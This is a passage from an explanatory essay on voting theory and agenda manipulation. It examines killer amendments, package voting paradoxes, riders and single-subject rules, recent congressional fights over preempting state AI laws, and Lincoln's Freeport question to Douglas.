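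Dowding gives the best reply on Riker's behalf. Arbitrary does not mean random, so the threat of removal can still work even if voters sometimes throw out a good official and keep a bad one. Bad conduct only has to make removal more likely. Riker himself described elections as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

Levmore's defence of majority rule helps to show when this veto works. He observes that even when the top options form a cycle, one-against-one majority votes never select an option that would lose to every other. A corrupt incumbent is such an option if most voters would prefer any of the challengers. Plurality rule is less reliable, because an incumbent whom 60 per cent of voters oppose can survive if those voters split between two challengers.

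The reply works only if election results respond to what voters think of their officials. If they respond well enough for voters to punish corruption, they can presumably also carry some information about what voters think of a policy. Dowding resists this inference, arguing that liberalism and populism are two interpretations of the same elections. But Riker can't call results too unreliable to show what a majority wants and also rely on them to discipline politicians, unless he explains why votes on people are so much more informative than votes on policies. A populist who claims only that votes are fallible evidence of what majorities want could accept most of Riker's examples.

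Ingham thinks the political implications of Riker's argument are the opposite of what Riker thought. Riker's definition of democracy requires only that voters be able to remove officials. Ingham imagines an election in which a challenger who wins a majority takes office only if a hundred dice all come up six. This system meets the definition because removal is possible, but it is too unlikely to worry any incumbent. Requiring that a majority always be able to remove an incumbent doesn't solve the problem. If only members of a privileged class stand for office and they all favour the same unpopular policies, voters can replace any incumbent, but only with someone who will govern in the same way.

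We can explain what is wrong with such a system only by saying that its policies ignore what citizens want, which is the idea Riker tried to do without. Direct democracy can be justified without that idea, because any majority in an assembly of all citizens can block any law, whether or not its preferences are consistent. Ingham compares the citizens to people in a taxi. A driver who can't settle on a destination and goes round in circles still controls the car, but a passenger who can't settle on one has no control over where the driver goes. So if there is no popular will, elections of representatives become harder to justify, and Riker's critique favours the populist institutions he opposed.

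Ingham does not claim that this kind of control is always worth having, and an assembly that has it is no better protected against heresthetic than the Roman Senate was.

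## Can an amendment be used to kill the bill it amends?

A killer amendment, or poison pill, is an amendment that passes and causes the defeat of a bill that would have passed without it. Riker described several. Researchers can count killer amendments more easily than other kinds of heresthetic because legislatures often record the votes on both the amendment and the bill.

### How a popular bill can fail

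Suppose a legislature of 100 members is considering a bill to build hospitals, and someone moves an amendment requiring union labour. The 35 labour members want the hospitals and prefer them with the amendment. The 30 rural members want the hospitals but would rather have none than pay for union labour. The other 35 members oppose the hospitals with or without the amendment. The legislature votes first on the amendment and then on the bill, amended or not.

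| Members | Plain bill against no bill | Amendment | Amended bill against no bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 labour | For | For | For |
| 30 rural | For | Against | Against |
| 35 opponents | Against | For | Against |
| Result | Passes 65–35 | Passes 70–30 | Fails 35–65 |

The unamended bill would have passed easily, but it never comes to a vote. The labour members and the opponents add the amendment, the rural members then withdraw their support, and the legislature builds nothing.

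Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* sets three conditions for a killer amendment. A majority must prefer the unamended bill to the status quo, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the unamended one, and a majority must prefer the status quo to the amended bill. Together these majority preferences form a cycle. The first condition rules out cases where the bill would have failed anyway, and the third rules out cases where the amended bill passes.

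The arithmetic also works without a cycle. Suppose the opponents dislike union-built hospitals even more than ordinary ones. If everyone voted honestly, the amendment would fail by 35 to 65 and the plain bill, which is then the Condorcet winner, would pass. The opponents can still defeat the bill by voting strategically for the amendment. The usual procedure of American legislatures can therefore miss the Condorcet winner when only one side votes strategically, although Levmore credits it with finding the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

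An opponent can look for a divisive amendment on almost any subject. Levmore imagines a majority that favours giving Egypt $1 billion in aid. An opponent might move to require Egypt to spend the money in the United States. If the majority holds together, the opponent might next move to raise the sum to $1.2 billion or to require Egypt to cooperate against terrorism. Levmore expects that almost any winning coalition would eventually split.

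### Why don't the bill's supporters vote the amendment down?

The labour members can save the hospitals as A could save the flood defences, by voting against the amendment they like. If all 35 do so, the amendment fails by 35 to 65 and the plain bill passes. Only 21 of them need to switch, since that changes the vote on the amendment from 70 to 30 in favour to 51 to 49 against. They would then get their second choice instead of their last, so a killer amendment ought to fail whenever the bill's supporters can foresee that the amended bill would be defeated.

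Perhaps members can't always tell that an amendment would kill the bill. In a 1990 study of strategic voting in Congress, Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers stressed that members may be unsure of one another's preferences. A labour member who thinks that most rural members will tolerate union labour has no reason to vote against the amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that such uncertainty is common in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues warn members about dangerous amendments.

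They put more weight on voters at home, following an argument that Arthur Denzau, Riker and Kenneth Shepsle made in 1985. A labour member who votes strategically goes on record against union labour. To justify this, the member has to explain the order of votes, what the rural members would have done next, and why a vote against union labour was the best way to get hospitals. Voters who don't follow or believe the explanation may conclude that the member has betrayed them, so voting honestly and losing the bill can be safer. Labour members are also tempted to leave the unpopular vote to others, since 14 of the 35 can support the amendment without endangering the bill.

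In 2003, Jeffery Jenkins and Michael Munger worked out when this pressure should be strongest. The amendment has to raise an issue that voters watch closely and can judge by gut feeling, and it has to divide the parties internally, especially the majority party. A technical change to an accounting rule would not work, because a member could vote either way without constituents noticing.

The difficulty depends partly on the procedure. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compares the amendment procedure, which Britain and the United States use, with the Norwegian parliament's method of voting on proposals one after another, which is common elsewhere in Europe. Under the Norwegian method, if the union-labour version comes first, the labour members vote for it and it fails by 35 to 65. The plain bill then passes by 65 to 35, so the labour members get their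 hospitals without casting a vote their supporters would dislike.

The order still matters. If the plain bill comes first and the labour members hold out for the union-labour version, the bill gets only the 30 rural votes. The union-labour version then fails too, and there are no hospitals. Bredereck and colleagues mention that some parliaments vote on the most extreme proposal first, which would protect the bill in this case. In tests on real voting data, they also found that rearranging the agenda could rarely make a chosen option win. But those tests kept the list of options fixed, and a killer amendment adds an option.

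### The Powell amendment

In July 1956 the House of Representatives debated a bill to help the states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that failed to comply with Supreme Court decisions. The Court had ruled against segregated schools two years earlier in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The House adopted the amendment on 5 July by 225 votes to 192, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). The amended bill then failed by 194 votes to 224.

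In Riker's reading, northern Democrats were in the position of the labour members, wanting both school aid and desegregation. Southern Democrats wanted the aid, but not if it required desegregation. The bill's opponents were mostly Republicans who objected to federal aid for schools but voted for the amendment anyway. The amendment would have failed if 17 of its supporters had switched sides.

The House never voted on the plain bill, so the roll calls can't show whether it would have passed. Even if all 194 supporters of the amended bill had also supported the plain one, it would have needed 16 more votes from the 224 members who voted no. It would have needed more if some northern members preferred no bill to one that paid for segregated schools. Riker assumed that most southern Democrats were ready to vote for the plain bill. Krehbiel and Rivers, John Gilmour in 2001, and Mackie questioned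 that assumption. If they are right, the plain bill lacked a majority even without Powell's amendment, so the amendment did not kill it.

Mackie (2003), in *Assuming irrational actors*, also points out that Riker told the story in two ways. At first Riker proposed either a natural cycle or strategic voting by the opponents of school aid. Later he dropped the natural cycle and revised his estimates of what members wanted. To explain why northern supporters of school aid had not voted the amendment down, he said that their constituents would not let them. But Mackie finds that the same legislators did vote strategically against desegregation when the same issues came up again in 1957, and he thinks this refutes Riker's second version.

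The 1957 vote shows that constituents had not made strategic voting impossible, but "destroys" is too strong. Members had by then seen a school bill fail with the amendment attached, which made a vote against the amendment easier to explain. The August 1957 vote also came more than a year before the next election, while the 1956 vote came four months before one. Pressure from voters could have been decisive in 1956 but not in 1957.

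Later events in 1957 are more awkward for Riker. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, a chronology from the papers of a civil rights lobbyist, records that the House defeated the anti-segregation amendment on 1 August. The school bill failed anyway, when members struck out its enacting clause, the opening words that give a bill legal force. School aid could evidently fail without such an amendment attached. But this House was newly elected, so its vote is only indirect evidence about the members of 1956.

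The best evidence on those members is the Democratic whips' count for the school bill. Before an important vote, the whips privately ask the party's members how they intend to vote. Lawrence Evans and three colleagues found the count, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that it listed enough southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes" on the unamended bill for it to pass comfortably. According to Evans (2012), in *Archival Sources Congressional Whip Count Database*, the Democratic counts for these years come from the papers of Carl Albert, then the party's whip.

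Members who tell a whip they lean yes may still vote no, and they risk little by telling their own party they will probably help. Even so, the count records what members said about the bill without the amendment before the vote, which is evidence that Krehbiel, Rivers and Gilmour did not have. On balance, Powell's amendment probably did kill the bill. This doesn't show that Powell meant it as a trick, since someone who thinks federal money should not pay for segregated schools has an honest reason to propose this condition, however the bill's opponents use it.

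### The Depew amendment

State legislatures chose United States senators until the Seventeenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, gave the choice to voters. In 1902 Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, attached a voting-rights provision to the proposal for direct election. Southern senators who favoured direct election would not accept federal protection of voting rights to get it. Riker claimed that Depew had contrived a cycle that blocked direct election for nine years.

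In a second chapter, *Assuming irrational actors*, Mackie counts 11 errors of fact and interpretation in this account. He finds no cycle when the Senate returned to direct election in 1911. The proposal failed early that year because neither the version with a voting-rights provision nor the version without it had enough votes. It passed later that year, after new senators took their seats.

Mackie's explanation is plausible because a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Under that rule the hospital bill would fail even without a killer amendment, since 65 votes out of 100 are not enough. A minority of just over a third can cause a long deadlock if it keeps voting no, so such a deadlock is much weaker evidence of manipulation than it would be under simple majority rule.

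Mackie is less convincing when he infers that there was no cycle in 1902 because there was none in 1911. The Senate's membership changed a good deal in those nine years, and by his own account enough new senators joined within a few months of 1911 to reverse the result. But the burden was on Riker to show that a cycle existed in 1902, and it is difficult to see how the later votes could show that. This is clearly the weaker of the two classic cases. Dowding finds Mackie less persuasive on theory but considers his attack on Riker's empirical claims powerful.

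### How many killers have researchers found?

In *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 amendments from the two Congresses of 1993 to 1996 that members of Congress had themselves called killers. He followed each related bill through archival sources and compared members' votes on the amendment with their usual positions to detect strategic voting. He found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare, and he could not attribute any bill's defeat to an alleged killer amendment.

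Members who dislike an amendment on its merits have reason to call it a poison pill even when it isn't one, because the charge can win over colleagues who like the amendment but want the bill to pass. Wilkerson's result shows that the accusation does not reliably predict whether an amendment will kill the bill.

Jenkins and Munger instead looked closely at particular episodes. They added two cases from the years after the Civil War, one concerning money for the College of William and Mary and the other an amendment by Senator Charles Sumner. Together with the Powell and Depew amendments and the Wilmot Proviso, in which Mackie finds no cycle, these brought the total to five supposed killer amendments in the history of Congress. All five concerned race, an issue on which voters were watching and a strategic vote was hard to defend. But scholars had found these cases more or less by accident,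 so their number cannot be used to estimate how often killer amendments occur.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins made the first systematic search for killer amendments over a long period. In the recorded House votes from 1953 to 2004, they found 134 bills and resolutions that failed on final passage. In 26 of these cases, the House had first adopted at least one amendment by roll call. They then used a statistical method that places legislators on two dimensions according to their voting records. They excluded cases where the amendment and the final vote divided members along the same single dimension, because the amendment had probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. This test and a similar one for the remaining votes left 20 cases.

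Next they checked whether the members who divided over the amendment had regrouped for the vote on the bill, as the rural members do in the hospital example. Only eight cases remained. The Powell amendment fitted best and was the only one they classed as a likely killer at this stage. After reading debates and press reports on the other seven, they concluded that the House had seen at most five killer amendments in more than fifty years, including Powell's.

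One of the others dates from 1983. The House was considering a bill to fund the Treasury, the Postal Service and other parts of government when it adopted an amendment that barred federal employees' health benefits from covering abortion unless the mother's life was in danger. Most Republicans opposed the bill with or without the amendment. Some liberal Democrats who would have supported the original bill voted against the amended one, and it failed. One member said afterwards that the bill would have passed with the votes of members who supported abortion rights.

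Finocchiaro and Jenkins suspect that the sponsors in this case mainly wanted to restrict abortion, though many of their allies were probably pleased to see the bill fail. The amendment still counts as a killer under the usual definition, which refers only to the effect. Heresthetic also requires intention, so the number of bills deliberately killed by amendment may be lower than five.

The search could also have missed some killer amendments. It covered only amendments that passed by recorded vote, and until the early 1970s House rules prevented recorded votes at the stage where members considered most amendments. It also looked for a second dimension, so it would miss a bill that opponents had defeated by voting for an amendment they disliked when the amendment and the bill fell on the same dimension. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, whose statistical method Finocchiaro and Jenkins used,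 had looked for that pattern and found little sign that it was common.

### Threats that leave no roll call

One objection is that these counts understate the importance of killer amendments because the most effective ones never come to a vote. If the hospital bill's sponsors expect the union-labour amendment to pass, they may withdraw the bill or offer the mover something to drop the amendment. In either case the threat has worked, but the roll calls don't record it.

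Finocchiaro and Jenkins accept this, and their figures make it plausible. The House defeated only 134 measures on final passage in 52 years, fewer than three a year, so its leaders evidently seldom held a final vote they expected to lose. The same reasoning weakens Wilkerson's result. Leaders had good reason to keep an amendment from a vote if they believed it would be fatal, so the 76 he studied may have been amendments they thought their bills could survive.

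Party leaders work hard to prevent unwelcome amendments. In the 1980s, the House majority party began to use rules restricting which amendments members may offer much more often, and all the likely killer amendments that Finocchiaro and Jenkins found date from before the middle of that decade. In the Senate, the majority leader can "fill the amendment tree" by offering enough amendments to occupy all the available places. According to *Filling the Amendment Tree* (2017), the Democratic leader Harry Reid did this 50 times between 2006 and 2012, partly to keep out poison pills. His Republican predecessor, Bill Frist, had done it only 12 times as leader.

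This is stronger evidence that leaders dislike amendments than that amendments kill bills. A leader may block an amendment because it would pass and make the bill worse, or because a recorded vote on it would embarrass members at the next election. *Filling the Amendment Tree* uses "poison pill" for any amendment that members of the majority would find difficult to vote on, a much looser meaning. We therefore can't infer how many bills leaders saved from the number of amendments they blocked.

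Nurmi's complaint that Riker's theory of succession can fit anything also applies to this reply. If a killer amendment succeeds, that confirms its power, and if none appears, the threat must have been enough. To avoid this, a researcher would need evidence outside the roll calls on the amended bill. Whip counts provide some, and so can a second vote. In the College of William and Mary case, the House voted on the original bill two months after the amended one had failed. A researcher could also look for bills that leaders withdrew under threat and later brought back under rules that barred the amendment. If such a bill passed soon afterwards with much the same members voting, the threat had probably stopped it before.

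A majority leader who fills the amendment tree to protect a bill also gives the minority another reason to obstruct it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* (2026) argues that, as chances to offer amendments declined, senators in the minority became less willing to help bring bills to the floor. Leaders then needed a formal vote to limit debate more often before the Senate could take up a bill.

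## What changes when separate questions are voted on as one package?

Suppose five council members are considering a playground, a bus shelter and a footbridge. Members 1, 2 and 3 each support a different project, and members 4 and 5 support all three.

| Member | Playground | Bus shelter | Footbridge | All three as a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For | Against | Against | Against |
| 2 | Against | For | Against | Against |
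| 3 | Against | Against | For | Against |
| 4 | For | For | For | For |
| 5 | For | For | For | For |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Fails 2–3 |

Bundling means putting several separable questions to one vote. If the council votes on each proposal separately, it builds all three. If the chair bundles them, and members vote according to how many parts they like, the package fails and the council builds nothing. Each proposal passes on its own with the votes of members 4 and 5 and one other member, who is different each time. Each of those three other members dislikes two of the three proposals, so they all vote against the package.

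If every preference is reversed, members 1, 2 and 3 each oppose a different proposal and members 4 and 5 oppose all three. Each proposal would fail alone by 2 votes to 3, but the package would pass by 3 to 2. A chair who can decide whether to bundle proposals can therefore block three popular ones or pass three unpopular ones.

### The Ostrogorski and Anscombe paradoxes

The table contains two paradoxes. One is Ostrogorski's paradox, named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes its simplest form, in which a majority of voters support a party that disagrees with the majority view on most issues. Here the two "parties" are the supporters and opponents of the package, and the opponents win even though each part of the package has majority support.

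Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, occurs when most voters are on the losing side on most issues. It can happen even when issues are voted on separately. If the council builds everything after separate votes, members 1, 2 and 3 each lose two votes out of three. As *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) points out, such a majority would have been happier if every decision had gone the other way.

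Ostrogorski's paradox can occur without Anscombe's. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example with five voters. One supports all three proposals, one the first and second, one the first and third, one only the first, and one none. The package passes by 3 to 2, although the second and third proposals would each fail alone. But if the group voted on each proposal separately, only the voter who supports all three would lose more often than win.

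Large majorities prevent Anscombe's paradox. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it can't occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the issues. That is because, for more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues, more than a quarter of all the individual votes must be on losing sides. In the council's case, 6 of the 15 votes are on losing sides.

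### How much could a hostile chair achieve?

Jones and colleagues imagine a chair who opposes the majority on every issue and can choose how to package the proposals. In one of their examples, seven voters consider nine proposals, seven of which would pass 4 to 3 on their own. Each voter likes only four of the nine, so all seven vote against a package containing all of them. The method resembles gerrymandering, in which a party draws electoral districts so that its opponents' votes are spread too thinly to win.

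Even when popular and unpopular proposals are put in separate packages, the popular package may fail and the unpopular one may pass. Jones and colleagues construct a case with 13 voters in which a package of 11 popular proposals gets two votes and a package of 10 unpopular ones gets ten votes.

To find out whether real opinions are as easy to exploit, the researchers used answers on 11 political issues from a large 2020 American survey to form 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. A computer then searched the ways of dividing the issues into packages. For every committee, it found a division that decided most issues against the majority, usually seven or eight of the 11. In the worst case, the majority got its way only on free trade agreements.

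This is good evidence that opinions with an ordinary partisan structure don't protect a group. But Jones and colleagues first removed the four issues with the most agreement, on which a majority would be hardest to defeat. They also excluded everyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which removed about nine in ten respondents. Their imaginary chair knows every member's opinions, and the members never try to amend or divide a package. When Jones and colleagues formed packages at random instead, the results agreed with the majority slightly more often than not.

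They nevertheless infer that a high proportion of existing law would lack majority support if legislators voted on it piece by piece. That doesn't follow, because the experiment measures what a well-informed manipulator could do, and legislatures may rarely have one.

### Why splitting a package isn't neutral

Voting on each question separately is a poor remedy when preferences are not separable, meaning that what people want on one question depends on how the group decides the others. For example, a legislature might vote to hire more teachers and then reject the taxes needed to pay them.

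Suppose a town can afford two of three projects: a pool, a clinic and a market hall. One councillor wants the pool and the clinic, another the clinic and the hall, and the third the pool and the hall. All three rank building everything last, because it would bankrupt the town. If they answer three separate questions on one ballot, and each votes for their favourite pair, every project passes by 2 to 1 and the town gets the result they all rank last. In *A Problem with Referendums* (2000), Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou warned that this can happen because voters who answer several questions on the same day can't make one answer depend on the result of another.

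The councillors could avoid bankruptcy by voting on one project at a time, because nobody would vote for the third once two had passed. But the chair could then decide which project failed by putting it last. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* proves that even perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences can end up with an outcome near the bottom of everyone's ranking when they vote on one issue at a time, and that changing the order can't always prevent it.

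The majority cycle over the empty plot is a similar case. Each of the three councillors agreed with the majority on two of the three pairs of options, but none agreed with it on all three, so the separate votes produced a combination of answers that no councillor gave. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) proves that every majority cycle produces such a combination when individual rankings are consistent.

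They also looked for such combinations in real ballots. In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. None of about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County matched the county's majority on all 28, which is unsurprising given more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. More strikingly, the county approved the first and third of three environmental bond issues and rejected the second, though fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen that combination. Twenty-six per cent had voted for all three and 25 per cent against all three.

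A combination that few people vote for may still be acceptable to many, as Brams and colleagues recognise. It may be almost everybody's second choice and nobody's first. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 per cent of members voted for both. Most Democrats and no Republicans backed the budget, while the trade agreement relied heavily on Republican votes. A member could easily have wanted one and not the other, whether or not the first passed, so the low figure is no reason to think that the House should have voted on them together. Separate voting is more likely to have been a problem for the bond issues, because someone may be willing to borrow for one project only if the state doesn't borrow for another. The ballots don't record how many voters thought that way.

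### Vote trades and riders

Counting how many parts of a package people like ignores how much they care about each part. Suppose three districts each want a bridge. Each bridge is worth 12 million to its own district and costs 9 million, split equally among the three districts. If the bridges are voted on separately, each one fails by 1 vote to 2, because two districts would pay 3 million each and get nothing. As a package, they pass unanimously, because each district pays 9 million and gets a bridge worth 12 million. This is an example of vote trading, or logrolling, that benefits everyone.

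A trade can also benefit a majority at a minority's expense. If each bridge is worth only 8 million to its district, two districts can still pass their bridges as a pair and gain 2 million each. The third district pays 6 million and gets no bridge, so the three together lose 2 million. Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that a series of trades, each good for the members who make it, can leave every member worse off.

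A rider here means a provision that most members oppose but accept because it is attached to a bill they want. Suppose a flood relief bill is worth 10 million to each district and a rider costs most districts 4 million. Members will pass the two together, although most would rather have the relief alone. A trade differs from a rider in what happens when the provision is removed. If the two districts dropped one bridge from their pair, they would lose a vote and the other bridge would fail too, whereas the relief bill would still pass without the rider. A rider costly enough to turn most members against the relief bill would be a killer amendment.

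People also use "rider" for a popular provision that is attached to another bill because time is short. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill to help victims of online child abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Senators put it into an amendment to the annual defence policy bill, hoping to pass both before the session ended. Attaching a provision in this way may give the majority what it wants.

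### Can courts stop unwanted bundles?

The constitutions of more than forty American states, but not the federal constitution, have a single-subject rule, which requires each law to deal with one subject. New Jersey adopted an early version in 1844. Many states that let citizens propose laws by petition apply a similar rule to those initiatives.

Courts usually ask whether the parts of a measure are reasonably related to a common purpose, but judges can describe a purpose as broadly or narrowly as they like. A Pennsylvania court remarked in 1895 that any two subjects, however far apart, come into a common focus if one steps back far enough. In 1982 California's supreme court upheld an initiative that changed the law on bail, evidence, sentencing and school safety, because all concerned the rights of crime victims. In 1999 it struck from the ballot an initiative that combined legislators'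 pay with the drawing of electoral districts, though both arguably concerned legislators' accountability.

The legal scholar Michael Gilbert argued in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) that courts should use the rule to stop riders but allow vote trades. This distinction is based on who benefits, but to apply it a judge would need to know whether the rest of the bill could have passed without the disputed part, the same question that makes killer amendments so hard to identify.

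Robert Cooter and Gilbert proposed another test for initiatives in *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010). Millions of voters can't bargain with one another as legislators do, so a package on the ballot is less likely to reflect a deal among them. Cooter and Gilbert would require separate votes when most voters' preferences on the parts are separable, and allow a package when they are not. The playground, bus shelter and footbridge would appear as three questions, while the pool, clinic and hall could appear together. Separability is a better guide than the word "subject", since a tax and the spending it pays for may be two subjects but one decision. Richard Hasen and John Matsusaka replied that judges have no reliable way to tell which preferences are separable. A survey could help, but somebody would have to conduct it before the dispute reached court. Jones and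 colleagues cite research that found preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues, which suggests that Cooter and Gilbert's test would break up many packages.

Matsusaka and Hasen also studied how appellate judges in five states voted on challenges to initiatives under the single-subject rule. Where courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges were much more likely to uphold initiatives that fitted their party's politics. Enforcing a rule meant to limit manipulation of the agenda can therefore give judges some power to manipulate it themselves. The rule's effect on legislatures is harder to measure, partly because few states without one are available for comparison.

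### The ban on state AI laws

Congress has no general single-subject rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill that also contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, wrote afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

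In the Senate, Republican leaders were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd Rule partly serves as a single-subject rule for such bills by keeping out provisions that are mainly not about the budget. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Senator Ted Cruz got around the rule by making the moratorium a condition for receiving additional federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version. But according to Axios (2025), some Republicans now objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, while others thought their states already had valuable AI laws.

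Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned it and joined Democrats in moving to remove the moratorium. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said that Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It then passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, and the president signed it on 4 July.

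The moratorium fits the narrow definition of a rider, since the bill passed without it and senators removed it once they could vote on it alone. The margin exaggerates the opposition, however, because Cruz himself voted to remove it, and senators who could see it would fail had little reason to go on record supporting it. The roll call therefore can't show how many senators objected to blocking state laws at all and how many objected only to this version.

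Supporters of federal preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law, soon looked for another bill to attach it to. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again circulating preemption language. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Cruz had proposed to apply much the same funding pressure by statute.

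In June 2026 the White House tried a different package. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, describes negotiations to combine a three-year block on state AI laws with the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas, and age verification. Blackburn, who was leading the work on the text, had said a year earlier that Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act before blocking state laws, so the offer looks like a vote trade with her. For other members, preemption might have been a rider on that act. The Senate had passed a version of the act by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House had never voted on it. The package was a trade, rather than a bill with a rider, if the House would not have passed the act without preemption.

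By late November 2026 none of these efforts had produced a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and covers only developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

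On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would set a minimum standard instead. States could keep more protective laws, but the federal standard would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether that would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now. A minimum standard would remove the main objection of 2025, that Congress was taking away state protections without replacing them, but it would also give up much of the uniformity that preemption's supporters wanted. The question passes in January to a House with a Democratic majority.

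## How does a new political division replace an old one?

Riker's most ambitious example of heresthetic lasted for decades. He argued that an alliance of southern planters with small farmers in the North and West dominated American politics from Thomas Jefferson's election in 1800 until 1860. Andrew Jackson rebuilt this alliance as the Democratic Party in the 1820s. Its opponents, first the Federalists and later the Whigs, represented commercial interests and wanted high tariffs, a national bank and federal money for roads and canals, but they usually lost on those questions. The Democrats won six of the eight presidential elections from 1828 to 1856.

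Slavery was an attractive issue for the losing politicians because it divided the winning coalition by region. A planter in Georgia and a farmer in Ohio could agree about banks and still disagree about whether slavery should spread west. The issue came up over Missouri's admission as a state in 1819, over antislavery petitions in the 1830s and over land taken from Mexico in the 1840s, and each time the coalition survived. Riker compared this process to natural selection. Losing politicians keep producing new issues, most of which fail, and occasionally one flourishes because it suits the circumstances.

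Two facts fit this account badly. First, as Mackie notes, northern Democrats, who belonged to the winning party, introduced the Wilmot Proviso. Riker could answer that they were losers inside their own party, which had denied their candidate, Martin Van Buren, the presidential nomination in 1844. Second, slavery also divided the Whigs, who had planters among their members too. Their party collapsed after 1854, while the Democrats did not split until 1860. The people who gained were politicians like Abraham Lincoln, who left the Whigs for the new Republican Party.

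### Lincoln's question at Freeport

Riker opened *The Art of Political Manipulation* with the Illinois Senate campaign of 1858, in which Lincoln challenged the Democratic incumbent, Stephen Douglas, who also hoped to become president. Douglas favored popular sovereignty, which let the settlers of each western territory decide whether to allow slavery, and he had put it into the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854. Three years later, in *Dred Scott*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. Since a territorial legislature got its powers from Congress, it presumably could not ban slavery either.

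On 27 August, in a debate at Freeport, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before they formed a state constitution. Kent (2024) explains in *Lincoln-Douglas Debates and the Freeport Doctrine* that Douglas had to offend either the voters he needed in Illinois that autumn or the southerners he would need two years later.

| Douglas's answer | Effect in Illinois, 1858 | Effect in the South, 1860 |
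|---|---|---|
| Yes, settlers can exclude slavery | Keeps voters who want the territories free | Offends Democrats who think *Dred Scott* guarantees their right to take slaves there |
| No, they cannot | Gives up popular sovereignty, the policy he is known for | Reassures those Democrats |

Douglas answered yes. According to the text in Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858*, he said that slavery could not exist "a day or an hour anywhere" without local police regulations, and that settlers who opposed it could elect a legislature that would refuse to pass them. The Illinois legislature chose the state's senators at that time. The Democrats kept their majority in it, and it returned Douglas to the Senate, according to Teaching American History's *Lincoln Douglas Debates*. But in 1860 southern delegates walked out of the Democratic convention, and the party ended up with two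 presidential candidates. Riker saw Lincoln's question as a trap that would cost Douglas either the 1858 Senate election or the 1860 presidential election.

Douglas had already given his answer before Freeport, which is a problem for this story. In a June 1858 speech, reproduced in the National Park Service's *Primary Sources*, Lincoln recalled that Senator Lyman Trumbull had put much the same question to Douglas before the 1856 election. Douglas could then say that it was for the Supreme Court to decide. After *Dred Scott* he needed another reply, and he gave it at Bloomington in July 1858. Burlingame's *Abraham Lincoln* shows that Lincoln reread that speech while drafting his questions. Lincoln had also predicted the answer in a letter of 31 July, adding, "If this offends the South he will let it offend them". What So Proudly We Hail's *Lincoln-Douglas debates* quotes Douglas telling the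 Freeport crowd that Lincoln had heard him say it "a hundred times from every stump in Illinois".

Douglas had other troubles with the South by then. In December 1857 he had broken with President James Buchanan, a fellow Democrat, over a proslavery constitution for Kansas, as Pinsker describes in *General Jackson is dead*. The Freeport answer did not immediately make him an outcast, either. Burlingame mentions a public letter of 4 October 1858, more than five weeks after the debate, in which Vice-President John Breckinridge, his southern rival in 1860, urged Douglas's re-election. Breckinridge may simply have preferred any Democrat to a Republican, but he evidently still considered Douglas acceptable.

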